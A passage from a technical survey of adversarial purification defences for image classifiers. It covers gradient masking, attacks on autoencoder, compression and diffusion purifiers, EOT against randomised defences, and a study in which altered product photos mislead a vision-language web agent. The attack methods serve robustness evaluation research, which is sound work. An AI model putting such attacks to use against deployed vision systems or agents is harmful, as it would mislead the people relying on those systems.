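| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The convolutional network got most of its apparent protection from the autoencoder, which cut its error on the old attacks from 100% to 2.6%. With the autoencoder attached, it was also the easiest network to fool with new attacks, which needed only 40% of the original distortion. A denoising autoencoder trained on random noise instead of attacked images had the same weakness.

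Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more "blind spots" because it is trained without knowledge of the classification task. They conclude that designers should train the whole network together and penalise its sensitivity to small input changes. Their own version, a classifier with such a penalty on each layer and no separate purifier, raised the distortion needed to fool it by 8% to 27%, while error on clean inputs rose by at most half a percentage point. The gain was modest, but it was measured with attacks on the complete system.

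A purifier can make the system slightly harder to attack without stopping the attack. Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, a purifier trained like a GAN to turn attacked images into natural-looking ones. They changed their usual attack only by replacing the classifier's logits Z(x′) in the loss with the logits of the purifier and classifier together, Z(g(x′)). The attack succeeded on every image, though the average L2 change rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

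The purifier moved these attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. It also made faint lines that the attack had drawn more pronounced. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same effect, with more unwanted noise in the purified images than in the attacked ones. Training the purifier on attacks against the full system reduced the problem but did not remove it, so the paper adds a term to the training loss that penalises the purifier's vulnerability.

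### A linear example

A case with two input values shows how a purifier can reconstruct natural data perfectly, stop an oblivious attack and still weaken the classifier.

Suppose the classifier computes the score

s(x) = x₁ + 3·x₂

and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. In natural data x₂ is always 0, so the data lie on a line. Take the input (1, 0), which is positive with a score of 1. The attacker may change each value by at most ε.

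Against the bare classifier, the best attack lowers both values by ε. The score becomes

(1 − ε) + 3·(−ε) = 1 − 4ε

The classifier fails once ε exceeds 0.25.

Now add the purifier

g(x) = ( x₁ − 5·x₂, 0 )

The purifier's output always lies on the line of natural data. Every natural input has x₂ = 0, so the purifier returns it unchanged, with zero reconstruction error.

An oblivious attacker with a budget of 0.3 submits (0.7, −0.3). The bare classifier's score would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which gives the wrong label. The purifier turns the input into (0.7 + 1.5, 0) = (2.2, 0), so the pair's score is 2.2. This gives the correct label and is higher than the clean input's score.

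A white-box attacker applies the chain rule. The classifier's gradient is (1, 3), and the purifier's Jacobian has rows (1, −5) and (0, 0). Their product is (1, −5), the gradient of the pair's score, x₁ − 5·x₂. The second value now has to go up instead of down. With the input (1 − ε, ε), the score is

(1 − ε) − 5ε = 1 − 6ε

The pair can be fooled once ε exceeds 1/6. At ε = 0.2, no attack can fool the classifier alone, because its score stays at or above 0.2. But the input (0.8, 0.2) fools the pair, because the purifier turns it into (−0.2, 0). The attacker moved the input by about 0.28 in L2 distance, and the purifier's output is 1.2 away from the original input. APE-GAN amplified its attackers' perturbations in the same way, though less strongly.

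Low reconstruction error on clean data does not limit how sensitive the purifier is to inputs away from that data. Every purifier of the form (x₁ + k·x₂, 0) reconstructs clean data perfectly, because x₂ is always 0 there, so clean reconstructions cannot reveal the value of k. Yet k determines the budget beyond which the purifier and classifier together fail, which is 1/(1 + |k|). With k = 0, the purifier discards x₂ and the limit is 1, four times that of the bare classifier. With k = −5, the limit is 1/6, lower than the bare classifier's 1/4.

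Training on attacked inputs helps only partly here. To map the oblivious attacker's input (1 − ε, −ε) back to (1, 0), the purifier needs k = −1. That purifier fully undoes the oblivious attack at every budget, but the pair fails beyond 0.5, half the limit for k = 0, because the learned correction works for one direction of attack and the attacker can choose another. An image has thousands of values rather than two, so the training examples leave far more directions uncovered.

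### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues gave a name to the gap between how vulnerable a system is and how vulnerable a test makes it look. They start from the adversarial risk R, which is the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. A real test uses a particular attack A and measures the average loss R(A) that this attack causes. The system's obscurity to A is the difference:

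obscurity(A) = R − R(A)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, obscurity equals the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. In the linear example at a budget of 0.3, the risk measured with the oblivious attack on the input (1, 0) is 0 and the true risk is 1, so obscurity is 1, its maximum.

The true risk is usually impossible to compute, because it requires finding the worst perturbation for every image. But any stronger attack gives a lower bound on a defense's obscurity to a weaker one. For the guided denoiser, the bound is exact on the images tested, because end-to-end PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. Transferred perturbations left 75% accuracy, so the obscurity to the transferred attack was 75 percentage points.

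A defense is obscure only relative to a particular attack, and an evaluator can often predict obscurity before running the attack by asking whether it would find adversarial inputs if they existed. There is no reason to expect this of an attack that computes perturbations on the classifier alone and then tests them on the purifier and classifier together. More steps make the perturbations better at fooling the classifier alone, but even with unlimited computing power, the search may never find one that also works with the purifier in place.

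Uesato and colleagues call a system transparent if some efficient attack has low obscurity. They argue that designers should want transparency because it lets a system's owners find out how badly it can fail before they deploy it. Adversarial training also depends on transparency, since it needs a quick way to generate strong attacks at every training step. A purifier that makes attacks take a lot of computation therefore also makes the system harder to evaluate and improve.

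Recent work still finds large gaps between a purifier's results against attackers who are unaware of it and those who optimise through it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in front of a vision-language agent, a model that reads a picture of a web page and acts on it. The agent had to choose the right product from five, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong one by up to 64/255, a visible change. With JPEG compression as the purifier, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages when the attacker was unaware of the purifier and on 8.3% when the attacker optimised through it. With a diffusion purifier that used four denoising steps, the figures were 87.5% and 57.5%, so the gap was at least 30 points for both purifiers. The test covered only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for the 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. The diffusion purifier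 did much better than JPEG under both attacks, but Lin and colleagues treat its 57.5% as an upper limit.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

The guided denoiser had useful gradients, but its first evaluation did not use them. In a system with gradient masking, by contrast, even an attacker who follows the gradient of the purifier and classifier together can miss adversarial images. A network can acquire masking during training, for example by learning weights that make the local gradient point in an unhelpful direction. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, through non-differentiable steps, random draws or very long computations. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

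Masking leaves traces, because it makes attacks behave in ways that a well-functioning attack could not. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more, so should never do worse.
- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
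- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image solid grey, at which point no classifier can do better than guess.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none. The suggested test is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- Larger budgets do not increase the attacker's success. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

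*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five tests for one defence, and the results follow the pattern expected when the gradients are useful. Accuracy was 76.81% after one step of PGD and 44.83% after 40. It was 70.13% against perturbations transferred from another network. As the budget grew from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and it reached 0% with an effectively unlimited budget. For the images on which PGD had failed, testing 100,000 random points per image found no adversarial examples.

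Hyperprior, a learned image compressor, shows the opposite pattern. *Keep It Real* used it to purify ImageNet photographs for a ResNet classifier. White-box PGD with perturbations of up to 4/255 left accuracy at 78.84%, as high as on clean images. After 400 steps with the true gradients, accuracy was still 79.06% at 2/255 and 77.84% at 16/255. Perturbations computed on the bare classifier lowered accuracy to 48.76%, and replacing the compressor's gradients with those of a U-net trained to imitate it reduced it to 0.98%.

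The researchers then replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers. At a perturbation size of 16/255, this attack reduced accuracy to 76.58%, slightly lower than the attack using the real gradient. The compressor's gradients were no more useful to the attacker than noise, and the system had almost no real robustness.

Gradient-free attacks are another way to check. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss by moving the image a short distance in a random direction and the same distance in the opposite direction, then comparing the two losses. It averages thousands of these estimates for each step. They tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255. The classifier's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, which suggests that PGD missed very little.

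Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, as Uesato and colleagues did, because an average can hide a group of images on which only the gradient-free attack works. They also warn that gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomised systems. So if both kinds of attack fail on a randomised purifier, that is weak evidence that it is robust.

### What the warning signs can miss

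Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not catch every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, because an ineffective defence can pass every test on it and some of the strongest defences do not meet every item.

One reason is that the signs can be absent when an attack has not run long enough. *Keep It Real* also tested CRDR, another learned compressor, at its high-realism setting. Under ten steps of white-box PGD, accuracy fell as expected with larger budgets, from 46.08% at 2/255 to 36.10% at 4/255, 24.36% at 8/255 and 13.86% at 16/255. But 400 steps lowered accuracy at 4/255 from 36.10% to 19.22%, so the ten-step attack had made CRDR look nearly twice as robust. Carlini and colleagues check for this problem by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack improves.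 For CRDR at 4/255, going from 200 to 400 steps lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the longer attack had nearly converged.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth sign, a very large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger attacks. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, showed such a gap between FGSM and AutoAttack, and PGD with no budget limit failed to reduce Adversarial Interpolation to 0% accuracy. An iterative attack that beats a one-step attack is therefore not always reassuring, because the defence may have learned to resist single large steps without becoming much more robust. Step size also matters. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step, whereas a single step of PGD usually uses a fraction of it and would do less damage even to a system with no masking.

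## Attacking the purifier's reconstruction

In an end-to-end attack, the attacker tries only to make the classifier output the wrong label, and treats the purifier as extra layers in front of the classifier. An attacker can also target the purifier's output and try to make it a poor copy of the input or a good copy of some other image. This kind of attack needs no access to the classifier. It has its own literature because autoencoders are also used to compress images, generate them and detect fakes.

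### Three objectives

Training usually keeps a purifier's reconstruction error small, so an obvious attack is to make it large. The attacker searches within the budget for the δ that maximises

‖ g(x + δ) − (x + δ) ‖²

One variant measures the squared distance between the purifier's outputs for the perturbed and clean images, ‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖². Another measures the squared distance between the codes that the encoder e produces for the two images, ‖ e(x + δ) − e(x) ‖².

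Alternatively, the attacker picks a target image w, perhaps from another class, and steers the purifier towards it by minimising

‖ g(x + δ) − w ‖² + C · ‖δ‖

The constant C sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the perturbation small. To target the code instead of the output, the attacker replaces the first term with the distance between e(x + δ) and e(w).

A third approach keeps the classification loss and adds a reconstruction term R with weight λ. The attacker maximises

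L( f(g(x + δ)), y ) + λ · R(x + δ)

Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary end-to-end attack. Of the three objectives, only this one contains the classifier f and the true label y. The other two don't measure whether a distortion changes the predicted label.

An attacker may want to maximize the purifier's reconstruction error, which is how much it changes the image, or to minimize it. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) formulates both goals. If the purifier changes almost nothing, a perturbation designed for the next model passes through intact.

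### Attacks on variational autoencoders

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to distort an input image so that an autoencoder would reconstruct it as a different image. They used MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and ran each attack with 100 values of C, the constant that balances closeness to the target against the size of the distortion. Optimizing the output to resemble the target image only blurred the output, so they matched the input's latent code to the target's instead. The output then moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the distortion of the input. Perturbations of the size that fools classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged.

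They found the same proportionality in classifiers when they plotted logits instead of probabilities. Softmax turns a steady change in the logits into a sudden jump in probability, which makes classifiers look much more fragile than autoencoders. This gives a purifier little protection, because its output goes to a classifier, and the label changes as soon as the purified image crosses a decision boundary, even if the image looks nothing like the attacker's target.

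At about the same time, *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) compared three attacks, mainly on a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder that is also trained against a discriminator. The classifier attack fooled a small classifier trained on the autoencoder's codes. The output attack moved the input's reconstruction towards that of a target image, and the code attack moved the input's code towards the target's code. On MNIST, the code attack needed the smallest average change to the input, with an L2 norm of 2.96, compared with 3.36 for the classifier attack and 3.68 for the output attack. It was also about three times as fast as the output attack, which has to decode an image at every step.

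The best attack depended on the dataset. When the target was a zero, the code and output attacks did equally well on MNIST. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the code attack, compared with only about 5 after the output attack. On photographs of faces, the output attack did slightly better. All the MNIST perturbations were large, about twice the L2 budget of 1.5 that Jalal and colleagues used for their classifiers. Random noise of the same size barely changed the reconstructions, so the direction of the perturbation mattered as well as its size.

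The attack reduced the small classifier's accuracy to 0%, and every wrong label was the one the attacker wanted. But many of the reconstructions did not show the target digit, so an attack can change the label without producing the intended picture. When Kos and colleagues reconstructed the attacked images and encoded them again before classifying them, the classifier's accuracy rose by 60% on average across their attacks.

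*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) compares output and code attacks on a common scale. Autoencoders have no clear equivalent of a wrong label, so the paper plots the input distortion against the remaining distance to the target for 51 values of C and measures the area under the curve. A score of 100 means the attack made no progress. A simple variational autoencoder scored 25 against code attacks and 27 against output attacks, averaged over three datasets. DRAW, which builds an image in 16 steps and attends to one patch at a time, scored 95 against code attacks but only 47 against output attacks, so testing code attacks alone would have made it look nearly immune.

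Some work assumes that the attacker can change the latent code itself. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) perturbs codes to make the decoder's output collapse, for example into an all-black image. Someone attacking a purifier controls only the image, so they can reach only the codes that the encoder produces from images within the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, nonetheless treats attacks on generative models as a warning about purifiers such as Defense-GAN, which rely on similar models.

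### Autoencoders with fading gradients

Some newer autoencoders look robust because attacks on them receive too little gradient. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to layers whose weight matrices have singular values near zero. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's matrix in turn, so a singular value of 0.001 leaves a thousandth of the gradient in that direction. The same layer may strongly amplify perturbations in other directions, which makes the network both fragile and hard to attack.

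Their remedy is to maximise a product of two distances. Let D be the change in the output and K the change in the code. The gradient of K · D is

K · ∇D + D · ∇K

If the decoder's layers reduce ∇D almost to zero, the term D · ∇K still gives the attack a direction. The full method, GRILL, replaces K with the sum of the changes after every intermediate layer, so it can also work around a faulty layer inside the encoder.

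In tests that used one perturbation for all images, GRILL distorted the output of NVAE, an autoencoder with near-zero singular values in many layers, 38% to 57% more than earlier attacks did. On DiffAE, which has one badly affected layer, the gain was 14% to 16%, though at perturbation budgets above 50/255, far larger than those usual for classifiers. On two autoencoders with better-behaved layers, GRILL did about as well as the earlier attacks. This pattern fits the fading-gradient explanation, but GRILL also gained up to 13% on a third well-behaved autoencoder, so fading gradients may not fully explain its advantage.

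GRILL's advantage grew when the team added a defence that adjusts the code before decoding and attacked the combined system. It rose to as much as 102% on NVAE and to 78% on β-VAE, one of the two autoencoders on which GRILL had shown no clear advantage before. A defence can therefore weaken an attack's gradients even when the original autoencoder does not. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured distortion rather than wrong labels, and their method does not extend directly to vector quantisation.

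### Attacks on current image generators

The large autoencoders in current image generators are also vulnerable to small perturbations. A generator's own autoencoder usually reconstructs that generator's images more accurately than it reconstructs photographs, so some detectors treat low reconstruction error as a sign of a fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three such detectors by raising the error on fake images. They used 20 steps of PGD on 300 generated images and compared the results with 100 real photographs.

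At perturbation sizes of 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors generally did no better than guessing. Attacking the reconstruction worked better than attacking the code. A perturbation computed for one autoencoder also worked on others, which came from two versions of Stable Diffusion and from Flux.

The main attack maximised LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that the detectors also use. Replacing it with mean squared error made the attack considerably weaker. The detectors depend on fairly small differences in error between real and fake images, so an attack that ruins detection may still leave a reconstruction good enough for a classifier.

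Diffusion purifiers appear harder to distort than these autoencoders. Yang and colleagues wanted to protect photographs from people who fine-tune image generators on them. Existing methods add a protective perturbation, but a diffusion purifier can remove it, so the team attacked the purifier. Directly maximising its training loss did not change the structure of its output. They suggest three reasons:

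- The purifier has no separate encoder, which is the weak point of generators such as Stable Diffusion.
- Its weights are fixed, so the attacker cannot corrupt them through training data.
- It adds only a moderate amount of noise, and removing that noise settles fine texture, not overall structure.

Their own attack, AntiPure, therefore targets fine detail and tries to make the network misestimate how much noise an image contains. They judged it by the visible damage to images from the fine-tuned generator, not by a classifier's labels.

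### The compression study

*Keep It Real* directly compares attacking a purifier alone with attacking the purifier and classifier together. Its purifiers are lossy image compressors. Each encodes an ImageNet photograph, discards some information and decodes the result. The decoded image then goes to a ResNet50 or a vision transformer. The classifiers use their usual pretrained weights, with no further training on compressed images.

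Designers of learned compressors train them to balance up to three goals:

loss = rate + a · distortion − b · realism

The rate is the estimated number of bits needed to store the image. Distortion is the difference between the decoded image and the original, and realism is how closely decoded images as a group resemble natural ones. The constants a and b are weights. HiFiC and the high-realism setting of CRDR include the realism term, while ELIC omits it. JPEG is a conventional format that involves no training.

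Most of the tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The end-to-end attack ran ten steps of PGD from a random start, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. The attack on the purifier alone ran for 20 steps and maximised the mean squared error between the attacked image and its reconstruction. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy at 8/255.

| Compressor | Clean images | Attack on classifier alone | Attack on purifier alone | End-to-end attack |
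|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 55.37% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 49.35% | 23.92% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 51.63% | 9.01% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 64.75% | 5.19% |

The attack on the purifier alone did much less damage than the end-to-end attack, even with twice as many steps. With HiFiC, it lowered accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 55 for the end-to-end attack. With CRDR, it lowered accuracy by 12 points, compared with 38. With JPEG, attacking the purifier did less damage than attacking the classifier alone.

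The HiFiC compressor held up better than the CRDR compressor when the attacker targeted only the purifier, but much worse when the attacker targeted the whole system. Choosing a purifier by how well its reconstructions survive an attack would therefore have favoured the wrong compressor.

Attacking the purifier alone was still less effective than the end-to-end attack when the budget was doubled to 16/255. Accuracy with HiFiC was 45.17% under the attack on the purifier alone and 3.08% under the end-to-end attack. With CRDR, it was 36.68% and 13.93%, respectively. The gap was even wider for the vision transformer at 8/255, where accuracy with HiFiC was 67.12% and 2.64%.

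A better attack on reconstruction may do more damage than these figures show, because mean squared error was the weaker choice in Demchenko and colleagues' tests and 20 steps may have been too few. But ten steps were also too few for the end-to-end attack, which reduced CRDR's accuracy at 8/255 to 6.46% on a subset of 5,000 images when run for 400 steps. Hyperprior, with its masked gradients, lost almost no accuracy to either attack.

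### Why a bad reconstruction can keep the right label

A perturbation δ changes the purifier's output by roughly J·δ, where J is the purifier's Jacobian. Let m be the classifier's margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The label changes when m falls below zero, and for a small perturbation the change in m is roughly

∇m · (J·δ)

An attack on reconstruction aims for a large change in the purifier's output in any direction, while an end-to-end attack aims for a change against the margin gradient ∇m. A large change at right angles to ∇m leaves the margin about the same. For instance, a photograph that comes out slightly darker all over can have a large squared error and still be easy to recognise.

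The sign of the change also matters, as the linear example from the previous section shows. The purifier was g(x) = (x₁ − 5·x₂, 0), the classifier's score was x₁ + 3·x₂, and the clean input (1, 0) had a positive score. The squared reconstruction error is 26·x₂², which depends on the size of x₂ but not on its sign. An attacker who maximises this error with a budget of 0.25 can therefore submit either (1, 0.25) or (1, −0.25). The purifier turns (1, 0.25) into (−0.25, 0), which the classifier labels incorrectly. It turns (1, −0.25) into (2.25, 0), which the classifier labels correctly, with a higher score than the clean input. Both inputs have the same reconstruction error, about 1.27, so the attacker succeeds or fails by chance.

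The classifier can also mislabel an image that the purifier has reconstructed well. Liao and colleagues' first denoiser brought pixels close to their original values but hardly improved the classifier's accuracy.

The attack on APE-GAN shows that an attacker can exploit a purifier's errors without aiming for them. Carlini and Wagner's loss had no reconstruction term, yet the purifier moved the attacked images further from the originals. The end-to-end gradient already contains the purifier's Jacobian, so the attack can find directions that the purifier amplifies and use the ones that help change the label.

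### DiffAttack: reconstruction as a source of gradient

If the end-to-end gradient already reflects the purifier's weaknesses, a reconstruction term should help mainly when that gradient is unreliable, most clearly with diffusion purifiers. These remove noise in many steps, each of which runs a deep network, so the gradient of the classification loss must pass back through thousands of layers and may vanish or explode.

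Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, added a loss at the intermediate steps. Let xₜ be the image at noise level t while the purifier is adding noise, and x′ₜ the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The two should be similar if purification is working well. The attack pushes them apart by maximising the deviated-reconstruction loss,

L_dev = average over t of α(t) · d( xₜ, x′ₜ )

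where d is a distance and α(t) is a weight for each noise level. The full attack maximises L_cls + λ · L_dev, where L_cls is a classification loss. Kang and colleagues set λ to 1.

An intermediate loss helps because its gradient has a shorter path back to the input. Suppose the purifier takes 100 denoising steps and each one shrinks the gradient by a tenth. By the time the gradient of a loss on the final image reaches the start of denoising, it has been scaled by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. For a loss on the image after ten steps, the factor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Real networks shrink gradients less evenly, but path length has a similar effect.

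The reconstruction loss uses only images that the purifier already produces. A classification loss at each intermediate step would be more direct, but the intermediate images are noisy, and an ordinary classifier gives poor gradients on them. Training a separate classifier for every noise level would take a lot of compute.

Kang and colleagues also prove a bound that links the loss to the purifier's accuracy. Under certain assumptions, the distributions of xₜ and x′ₜ can differ greatly only if the perturbation is large or the denoising network estimates the data distribution poorly. When the perturbation budget is small, a large difference therefore indicates errors in the network's estimate. The bound does not involve the classifier, so the attack still needs L_cls to make those errors produce a wrong label, and too large a λ would outweigh L_cls.

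The table compares DiffAttack with the gradient attack that Nie and colleagues had used on their diffusion purifier.

| Data and classifier | Budget | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.5 in L2 | 78.58% | 64.06% |
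| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |

With another type of diffusion purifier, accuracy at 8/255 was 75.00% under a BPDA attack and 54.69% under DiffAttack. Kang and colleagues used 512 images for each test, so the differences of 20 points or more are much larger than sampling error.

Spreading the loss over the whole range of noise levels worked better than applying it to the same number of levels at only one end. Adding a reconstruction term does not necessarily make an attack stronger. An older attack, which combined the classifier's gradient with the difference between the input and the purified image, left accuracy at 77.83% on the first system in the table and was weaker than the earlier attack listed there.

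DiffAttack also introduced a memory-saving way to compute gradients through the whole chain, and it kept optimising images that the system had already misclassified, so the comparison with earlier attacks does not show how much of the gain came from the new loss. Later attacks that used exact gradients of the classification loss alone did better than DiffAttack, which suggests that the reconstruction term was mostly compensating for inaccurate gradients.

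## Purifiers that sample at random

Many purifiers draw fresh random numbers for every image. The purifier g and classifier f together compute f(g(x, ξ)), where ξ is all the random numbers drawn in one run. A white-box attacker knows how the system generates ξ, but not which values it will draw for the attacked image. The randomness makes attacks harder to compute, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes the system safer.

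### Where the randomness enters

In a variational autoencoder, only the code is random. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the input before denoising it. The common version, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), also adds a little noise after each denoising step. The DDIM version (denoising diffusion implicit model) doesn't, so all its randomness comes from the noise added before denoising.

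Other systems pick the purifier itself at random, as MagNet does from its eight autoencoders. BaRT, the Barrage of Random Transforms, combines image transformations from a list of 25 and draws each one's settings at random.

A diffusion purifier's random noise can affect its output far more than the attacker does. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that on CIFAR-10 the purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance as changing the input by the amount an attacker is allowed. With the DDPM version, purification increased the average L2 distance between attacked images and the originals from 1.1 to 3.6.

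### Averaging the gradient over many draws

Once ξ is fixed, the pair is an ordinary network and backpropagation gives its exact gradient. But the defender will use a different ξ, for which the gradient may point elsewhere. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore aims at the average loss over all draws. Athalye and colleagues estimate its gradient at each attack step from m independent draws:

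(1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( f(g(x, ξⱼ)), y ), for j = 1 to m

If the gradient for one colour value has standard deviation s across draws, the error of the average over m draws has standard deviation s/√m. Halving this standard deviation takes four times as many draws.

PGD under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the average gradient for one colour value is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with standard deviation 5. One draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, an average of 25 draws 84% of the time, and an average of 100 draws 98% of the time.

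An attack with k steps and m draws per step needs k × m gradient computations, and extra steps can partly replace extra draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran attacks on five defences that earlier attackers had broken with EOT or similar averaging. They used one draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Every attack still succeeded on at least 96% of images. Small steps average the gradient implicitly, because errors from successive draws tend to cancel.

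EOT helped when the defence was more random. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures and ran a targeted attack limited to 1,000 gradient computations. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with ten noise draws per step and on 34.8% with one.

Averaging removes random error but cannot correct a gradient that is wrong on every draw. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable derivative, so its first evaluation used an approximation for them. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that this approximation was ineffective, and they built a stronger attack using exact gradients of the transformations.

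### Why a random sample has a derivative

A variational autoencoder computes its code as z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ξ. The network draws ξ separately from the image x, so z has a derivative with respect to x. For a given ξ, the derivative with respect to one colour value is μ′ + σ′ · ξ, where μ′ and σ′ are the rates at which the centre μ and width σ change with that value. If μ′ is 2, σ′ is 0.5 and ξ is −1, the derivative is 1.5. The attacker then multiplies this by the derivatives of the decoder and classifier.

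The first step of a diffusion purifier has the same form. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, write the noisy image as

xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ξ

where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The derivative with respect to x is √ᾱ, whatever the draw. Because the distribution of ξ does not depend on x, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, which is what EOT estimates.

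### Single draws, votes and repeated attempts

For a random defence, "classified correctly" needs a definition. Let p be the probability, over the defender's draws, that the pair labels a particular attacked image correctly. Three measures follow from it:

- Single-draw accuracy is p itself. The system runs once and returns that label.
- Vote accuracy is the probability that the correct label wins among many independent draws.
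- Repeated-attempt accuracy is the probability that all N independent runs are correct, which is pᴺ. It applies when the attacker can submit the image again and needs only one success.

If p is 90%, the probability that 20 attempts are all classified correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the attacker has about an 88% chance of at least one success. A vote over 21 draws is wrong less than once in 700,000 times, because at least 11 draws would have to be wrong.

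| Correct on one draw | Correct by vote over 101 draws | Correct on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 100% | 82% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 60% | 98% | 0.004% |
| 40% | 2% | Almost 0% |

The table assumes two classes. A vote helps when p is above one half and hurts when p is below it, so an attacker facing a vote only has to push p below one half. The vote also makes the system nearly deterministic, so resubmitting an image that failed gains the attacker little.

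A test-set average does not show these differences. Single-draw accuracy of 90% could mean that 90% of images are always classified correctly, or that every image is classified correctly 90% of the time. Over 20 attempts, 90% of images would be classified correctly every time in the first case, but about 12% in the second. Evaluators need to run each attacked image many times to tell the two cases apart.

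Random defences differ in how many predictions they use to label an image. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* notes that designers use one when there is little randomness, 30 for random cropping, and 500 or more for the most random systems. It also describes a stricter rule, "match all", which rejects an image unless every run gives the same label. If each run has a 90% chance of giving the correct label, this rule would accept an image with its correct label only 12% of the time over 20 runs. Gao and colleagues consider the rule too strict even for clean images.

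As Liu and colleagues point out, diffusion purifiers usually classify a single draw. A single draw cannot provide the certificates that randomised smoothing can provide by adding noise and taking a vote. Voting also takes a long time with a slow purifier. *NADD* takes 1.08 seconds to purify an ImageNet picture on one H100 graphics processor, so 500 runs in sequence would take nine minutes.

### A purifier that tosses a coin

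A small example shows how randomness can both protect a system and distort its evaluation. The earlier linear classifier computes the score x₁ + 3·x₂ and labels the clean input (1, 0) positive. A purifier placed in front of it tosses a fair coin, leaving the input unchanged on heads and reversing the sign of x₂ on tails. Natural data have x₂ = 0, so the purifier never changes them.

The pair's score is x₁ + 3·x₂ on heads and x₁ − 3·x₂ on tails. With a budget of 0.3, the result depends on the attacker:

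- An attacker who knows the toss submits (0.7, −0.3) for heads or (0.7, 0.3) for tails. Either way the score is −0.2, so accuracy is 0%.
- An attacker who knows only that the coin is fair has to choose one of these inputs and will succeed half the time. No allowed input fools both outcomes, because the two scores add up to 2·x₁, which is at least 1.4. Accuracy is 50%.
- An attacker who lowers the average score finds that the two x₂ terms cancel. The average gradient is (1, 0), so the attack submits (0.7, 0), which is correct on both outcomes. Measured accuracy is 100%.

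The rise from 0% to 50% is real protection against an attacker who cannot predict the toss, but the further rise to 100% comes from a poor attack. EOT with the cross-entropy loss and a random starting point would usually drift to one side and find the 50% attack, so the choice of loss matters as well as the number of draws.

The protection also applies to only one attempt. If an attacker submits (0.7, −0.3) twenty times, the probability that all twenty attempts fail is about one in a million.

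### The trade-off with invariance

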